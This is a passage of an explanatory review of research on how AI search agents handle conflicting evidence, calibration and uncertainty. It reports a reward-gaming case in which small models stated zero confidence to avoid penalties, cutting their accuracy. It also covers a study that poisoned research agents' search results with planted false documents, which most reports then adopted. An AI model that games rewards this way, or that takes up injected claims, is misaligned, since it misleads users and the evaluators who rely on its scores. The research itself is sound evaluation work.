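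*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a related effect, in which retrieved documents inflate the probabilities that models assign to their own words. A system that uses these probabilities to decide when to stop searching or abstain may therefore stop too early or answer when it shouldn't.

The experiment by Xuan and colleagues doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Prompting the model to use code lowered its mathematics accuracy (from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500), so its lower confidence might partly reflect trouble with the tool. The experiment also didn't vary whether the search results conflicted.

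The effect of search probably also depends on the task. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested forecasting agents, found that search consistently helped with economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and science. It also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

Xuan and colleagues then tried to train search agents to state better-calibrated confidence. One reward gave 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so a model can avoid any penalty on a question it is likely to get wrong by giving up and stating zero confidence. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the small Qwen model's ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but also cut its accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%.

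The alternative reward gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, while still penalising confident mistakes. Accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%, and ECE fell to 0.303. So the model with the best calibration score had stopped answering about half the questions it could previously get right. The models in these experiments had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

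### False conclusions in research reports

Longer research tasks give an agent more chances both to check a false claim and to carry it forward. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues introduced MisKnow-Agent, which produces credible-looking documents supporting a false conclusion. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. The agents wrote reports on 100 research tasks, and a report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

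Without planted documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, as the share peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. The apparent authority of the sources mattered more. When they looked most authoritative, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 46.2% when they looked least authoritative.

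The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered. Adoption was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last, so a false source can mislead an agent without ranking first. This counts against positional anchoring as a general explanation, though research agents that gather many pages may depend less on ranking than the simpler agents in the Synthetic Web.

Timing had a much larger effect. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared after the last one, just before the agent wrote its report. After early exposure, later searches can still turn up better evidence. The 85.5% therefore partly reflects the agent having no further step in which to check a claim.

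Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each agent retrieved at least one planted document and, when it did, how often it adopted the false conclusion. The next table shows both rates. Multiplying them gives the overall rate of adoption.

| Agent and model | Retrieved a planted document | Adopted the conclusion after retrieving one | Overall adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
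| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

On WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B have similar overall rates for different reasons. Intern-S1-Pro often missed the planted documents but usually accepted their conclusion when it found them, while Qwen3.5-397B almost always found them and rejected the conclusion about half the time. The overall rate alone would make Intern-S1-Pro look nearly as good as Qwen3.5-397B at rejecting false conclusions.

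All three models could identify the falsehoods when asked directly. Zhu and colleagues had five models, including these three, check every planted document using search, and kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The agents therefore failed mostly because they did not check, much like the models that could identify which medical studies were independent but did not use that information when combining them.

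Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions, in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. But Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources. An agent might reasonably trust material from its user more than a page it found itself.

On DeerFlow, adoption ranged from 60% to 76%, depending on the model. It fell to between 37% and 57% when the agent was instructed to verify important claims and to qualify or omit those with weak or conflicting evidence, and to between 20% and 58% when a second agent checked the finished report instead. Using both worked best for two of the models but was worse than either alone for Intern-S1-Pro, possibly because the checking agent found the planted documents again and accepted their claims.

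A report that avoids the false conclusion counts as a success whether the agent explained why the claim was wrong, mentioned it as uncertain, or never found it, so a success doesn't necessarily mean the agent disclosed a conflict. Some false conclusions concern things that don't exist, such as an invented software feature, and there may be no page that contradicts them. The agent then has no second source to report and has to notice that the evidence it would expect to find is missing.

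## What the scores show about how agents represent uncertainty

To handle a disagreement well, an agent has to detect that its sources conflict, form a degree of belief that fits the evidence, and express it in its answer. On the trade question, it might notice that $308.4 billion and $420.05 billion can't both be the value of the same goods, judge that neither count is clearly better, and report both.

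A single score often can't show which ability failed. An agent that gives only the American figure may have missed the Chinese one, seen it and dismissed it, or taken it seriously but left it out. Another agent might write "official sources differ" out of habit, without comparing any figures.

| Kind of test | What it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with a reference answer | Which source the agent sided with | Whether it noticed the other source |
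| Grading whether the answer reports a conflict | Expression | Whether the wording reflects a real comparison |
| Asking the model to name the type of conflict | Detection, when prompted | Whether it would notice or mention the conflict unprompted |
| Asking for a confidence percentage | Expressed belief | Why the agent is unsure |
| Reading the model's internal activity | Whether the model holds information about the conflict | Whether it uses that information |

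*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides confidence into the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the percentage it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly calibrated in another, so a good Brier score for stated percentages doesn't show that the model's prose conveys the right amount of doubt.

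### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

Two agents can both state 50% confidence for very different reasons. One has found no evidence, while the other has found ten studies on each side. A Beta distribution can represent the difference. Beta(*a*, *b*) describes a belief about an unknown proportion, such as the share of future studies that would support a claim:

mean = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

variance = *ab* / [(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]

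Under Beta(1, 1), every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each supporting study then adds 1 to *a*, and each opposing study adds 1 to *b*.

| Evidence | Belief | Mean | Variance | Mean after one more supporting study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.667 |
| One study on each side | Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.600 |
| Ten studies on each side | Beta(11, 11) | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.522 |

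An agent that reports only the mean reports 50% in all three cases. A test could tell the cases apart by giving the agent one more study and measuring how far its estimate moves. As the last column shows, the estimate should move by 17 percentage points if the agent had no evidence, but by only 2 if it had twenty studies.

Counting this way assumes the studies are independent. If ten supporting articles all repeat one study and ten opposing articles all repeat another, the right belief is Beta(2, 2), and Beta(11, 11) is far too confident.

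The probabilities also depend on what is unknown. Suppose instead that a claim is either true or false, and that each source is right 65% of the time. Ten reports on each side then cancel out, so an agent that has read them and an agent that has read none both start at 50%, and one more supporting report moves both to 65%. Their answers should still differ, because only the first agent has two documented positions to tell the reader about.

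*AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses language models to look for surprising scientific hypotheses, and its measure of belief separates ignorance from balanced evidence. It samples a model's opinion of a hypothesis many times and turns the results into a Beta distribution. The model can answer "cannot comment" if it has no relevant evidence, which leaves the distribution wide. However, repeated samples from one model are not independent evidence about the world.

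The distinction also explains why a test of factual recall is a poor substitute for a test of conflict handling. A recall test can measure how often a model guesses when it can't recall a fact, where it should usually abstain instead. On the trade question, a model that never guesses could still give only the American figure, because repeating a figure from a government website isn't guessing.

### Measuring the two separately

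Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, built a system that calculates missing evidence and conflict as separate quantities before it writes an answer. A small language model reads each retrieved passage and assigns a number of units of evidence to each candidate answer. If there are *M* candidates and the passage gives *e*ⱼ units to candidate *j*, then:

*S* = *M* + Σ*e*ⱼ

belief in candidate *j* = *e*ⱼ / *S*

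vacuity = *M* / *S*

Vacuity is the share of belief left unassigned for a passage. The conflict between two passages, *K*, is calculated by multiplying the belief assigned to each candidate based on the first passage by the belief assigned to each different candidate based on the second, then adding up the products.

For example, suppose the American and Chinese customs reports each give 18 units to their own figure and none to the other. For each report, *S* is 20, the belief is 0.9 and the vacuity is 0.1. The conflict between the reports is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two irrelevant pages would each have a vacuity of 1, and the conflict between them would be 0.

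The system then combines the two quantities into one uncertainty score, which for two passages is 0.6 × *K* plus the product of their vacuities. The system answers directly if the score is below 0.35, explains that sources disagree if it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and abstains if it is 0.65 or higher.

| Two retrieved passages | Vacuity of each | *K* | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
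| Strong support for different answers | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.50 | Explains the disagreement |
| Both irrelevant | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Abstains |
| Strong support for the only answer (18 units each) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.003 | Answers directly |
| Weak support for the only answer (half a unit each) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 | Explains a disagreement that doesn't exist |

The last row shows that merging the quantities gives weak agreement and strong conflict similar scores, so they lead to the same kind of answer. The system also calculates the average conflict between passages, which would distinguish the two cases, but uses it only as a diagnostic. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.6, the trade reports would score 0.82 and the system would abstain.

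Hossain and colleagues tested the system on ambiguous questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages. When sources conflicted, the system acknowledged and summarised the conflict 51.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG, the best of the three systems they compared it with. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps but don't involve conflicts, it abstained only 5.2% of the time, so it wasn't just refusing every question.

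When the researchers kept the evidence calculations but removed the step that chooses the type of answer, the score fell from 51.2% to 29.8%. So measuring a conflict led to little disclosure unless the software also told the model to disclose it. The models were from the 2024 Llama 3 family, and newer ones may need less direction. The system also treats all passages as equally reliable and doesn't check for copied passages.

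### Other ways to earn a good score

An agent that hedged on every CONFLICTS query by treating it as a debate would give the response that Cattan and colleagues expect for only 115 of the 458 queries (25%). An agent that never mentioned a disagreement but always gave the correct, current answer could pass 228 (50%), because that answer is enough when the sources don't conflict, or when they conflict because of outdated information or misinformation.

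On a test made up entirely of disputes, an agent that always hedges would instead beat one that never mentions disagreement, though neither adjusts its behaviour to the evidence. An evaluator can detect this failure by reporting how often an agent describes a debate when there is one and how often it does so when there isn't. Both rates are 100% for the agent that always hedges and 0% for the one that never mentions disagreement, so the difference between the rates is zero for each agent.

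Following a prompt closely can also look like good judgement. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source only once, and their estimates got worse when reports from the same source had independent errors.

Following the instruction discards evidence in such cases. If each report is right 65% of the time, three independent reports that agree should raise the probability from 50% to 86.5%, while counting them as one report gives 65%. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of 744 problems, yet the instruction brought its estimates closer to the correct probability. Grading the models on compliance alone would have reversed their correct ranking.

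Training can also produce the expected form of answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence on factual questions, which cut its expected calibration error from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of its wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. This helps users, but a model could achieve it by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, without learning to compare sources.

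A model trained on a grader's scores may also learn to give whatever explanations score well, such as a stock explanation that fits any disagreement. An evaluator could check for this by replacing the explanation in a good answer with one from an unrelated dispute. If the score stays the same, the grader is rewarding the form of the explanation. The evaluator could also ask a follow-up question whose answer depends on the cause of the disagreement, such as which trade figure to use for estimating tariff revenue.

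### Changing the evidence

A stronger test changes the evidence while keeping the question the same. The explanations for a good score then predict different results:

| Explanation for the good score | If the evaluator removes one side of the conflict | If the evaluator adds independent support for one side |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tracks the evidence | It stops reporting a conflict between its sources | Its belief moves towards that side |
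| It hedges on everything | It still reports a conflict | Nothing changes |
| It follows the prompt's format | It still fills in any space the prompt provides for a conflict | Little changes |
| It has learned the grader's preferences | It may keep using phrases that earned credit | Its wording may change more than its belief |

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, ran an early version of this test. They gave models science questions with different kinds of evidence and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 questions:

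| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct passage, plus contradictions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradictions of every sentence | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Adding contradictions to the correct passage lowered confidence by only 0.9 points, but accuracy also fell by only 1 point, so the model had little reason to be less confident. The small drop doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to notice the conflict, since it may have known enough science to reject the false sentences. Evaluators should therefore check whether confidence changes by the right amount, not just whether it changes. In the last two rows, misleading evidence and irrelevant evidence led to almost the same confidence, so it is hard to infer the cause of a confidence level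 from the percentage alone.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains hypotheses about drugs, genes and inherited traits, half of them supported by a real experiment. A model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, and the researchers compare its stated probability with and without each additional result.

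On average, every model's probability rose after supporting results, fell after opposing ones and changed little after inconclusive ones. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol generally gave probabilities that were too low, and neither had a significantly better Brier score than answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.25.

The size of the changes was also wrong. Igoe and colleagues measure each change by how much it multiplies the odds, using a logarithmic unit called the deciban:

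*w* = 10 log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Going from 50% to 80% changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 6 decibans. The researchers checked how much more often hypotheses turned out to be supported after changes of that size. If the outcomes justified only 3 decibans, the model should have gone to about 67%. They found that models tended to overreact in this way, and that the order of the results affected the models' beliefs.

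Training on the Brier score or a similar measure largely corrected the probabilities. But when Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones did not carry over, although its calibration did. A benchmark that reported only calibration would not have shown this failure. The model had learned a sensible range of probabilities, partly because half the hypotheses in every subject were true, but it had not learned which evidence mattered in the new subject.

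In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), four open models checked claims against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia. They assigned the highest probability to their verdicts when all three sources led to the same verdict, and the lowest when none agreed. This suggests that disagreement affects confidence, but the claims that divide sources may also be harder for other reasons. Comparing a model's confidence on the same claim with and without one of the sources would rule that out.

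A good test should also include changes that ought to have no effect. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) does this with 14 versions of each problem. Repeating a report from the same evidence root leaves the correct probability unchanged, while a report from a new root changes it by an amount the researchers can calculate. An agent that becomes more confident with every repetition is treating repeated reports as new evidence.

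A source's apparent credibility can also affect whether models accept a claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same false claim to different sources. Models adopted it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, and they were especially likely to accept it when it was presented as the output of a lookup tool. Giving weight to credible sources is sensible, but the only evidence of credibility here was a label in the prompt. A test that changes the balance of evidence should therefore keep the labels constant or vary them separately.

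### What models register internally

A model's internal activity can show whether it registers a conflict that it doesn't mention in its answer. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, matching sets of passages with and without a conflict. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to tell the two apart.

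Yang and colleagues studied six types of conflict, and for most of them the probe's AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Given one conflicting and one consistent set, the probe scores the conflicting set higher more than 85% of the time. The models' processing therefore contains information about the conflict, though a probe can pick up any difference between the sets, including wording. Conflicts over dates and shared names showed up earliest, which the researchers attribute to explicit markers in the text.

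The answers still relied disproportionately on the first passage. The researchers measured this in Llama-3.1-8B by removing passages in different combinations and calculating how much each removal reduced the probability of the response. When passages described different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total effect. Equal use of the roughly three passages would have given it about a third.

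Yang and colleagues then adjusted Llama's internal activity towards the average of its activity when it read each passage alone. As a result, Llama used the passages more evenly, and its accuracy on conflicts involving dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, so the first-passage bias was evidently part of the problem. However, the adjustment didn't use the conflict signal that the probe had found, so the result doesn't show that this signal influences what the model writes. A summary can also draw evenly on every source without mentioning that they disagree.

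An experiment by Liu and colleagues provides more direct evidence that models can detect conflicts they haven't taken into account. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used ten Google results to choose between two answers to questions about common misconceptions. It then compared each claim in its response with each document. The researchers gave it the conflicts it had found and asked it to answer again.

A separate checking step raised one model's accuracy from 84.85% to 88.96%, while a general instruction to pay attention to the evidence raised it only to 86.78%. Among the 221 questions where the check found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The three other models improved by 1 to 2.5 points. The check made available information that the models hadn't used the first time.

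A model's stated confidence may also be partly disconnected from its internal signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. It also cites earlier results in which small models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. If such a model reports high confidence after reading two contradictory pages, that is weak evidence that it missed the contradiction.

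### Uncertainty lost between steps

Many search agents use separate components to choose a query, read the pages and write the answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty is often lost when one component passes its result to the next. If the page reader passes on only "$308.4 billion", the component that writes the answer can't report the Chinese figure or detect the page reader's uncertainty.

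Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same query both times, so the next component has no way to distinguish a firm choice from a near tie. They call this "confidence laundering" because an uncertain decision now looks like a reliable input.

They tested a small model, Qwen-1.5B, on questions that it answered with a web search tool. For each question, they sampled 20 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy:

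*H* = −Σ*p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Twenty matching answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The researchers then tried to predict whether the entropy was high or low from what the model might pass on. The model's internal activity predicted this better than the answer alone, the answer with a numerical score, or the answer with a written description of the uncertainty.

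Entropy measures how much an agent's answers vary, not how much its sources disagree. An agent that chose the American figure all 20 times would have an entropy of 0, even if it had read the Chinese figure each time. Written text may also be enough to convey a conflict between sources, because a component can pass on both figures and where they came from. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the sources to its summary worked well in the earlier experiment with fictional claims.

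Reliable confidence at each step doesn't guarantee reliable confidence in the final answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that errors at different steps are often related. Suppose an agent takes two steps, reports 80% confidence in each, and is right 80% of the time on each. Both steps are right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if they always happen together, and 60% if they never do.

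Lin and colleagues measure calibration at several checkpoints during a run. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For instance, an agent that always states 70% confidence looks perfectly calibrated overall if it is right 90% of the time at early checkpoints and 50% at late ones. A search agent with this pattern would be 20 points overconfident at the end of the run, when it writes its answer.
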